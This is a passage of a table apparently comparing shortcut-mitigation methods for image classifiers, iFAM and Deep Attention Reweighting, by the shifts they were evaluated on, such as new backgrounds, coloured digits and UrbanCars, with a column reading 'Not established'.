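| iFAM | New backgrounds; indoor scenes; X-rays without tubes | Not established |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | New backgrounds; coloured digits; hair colour in portraits; two shortcuts in UrbanCars | Not established |
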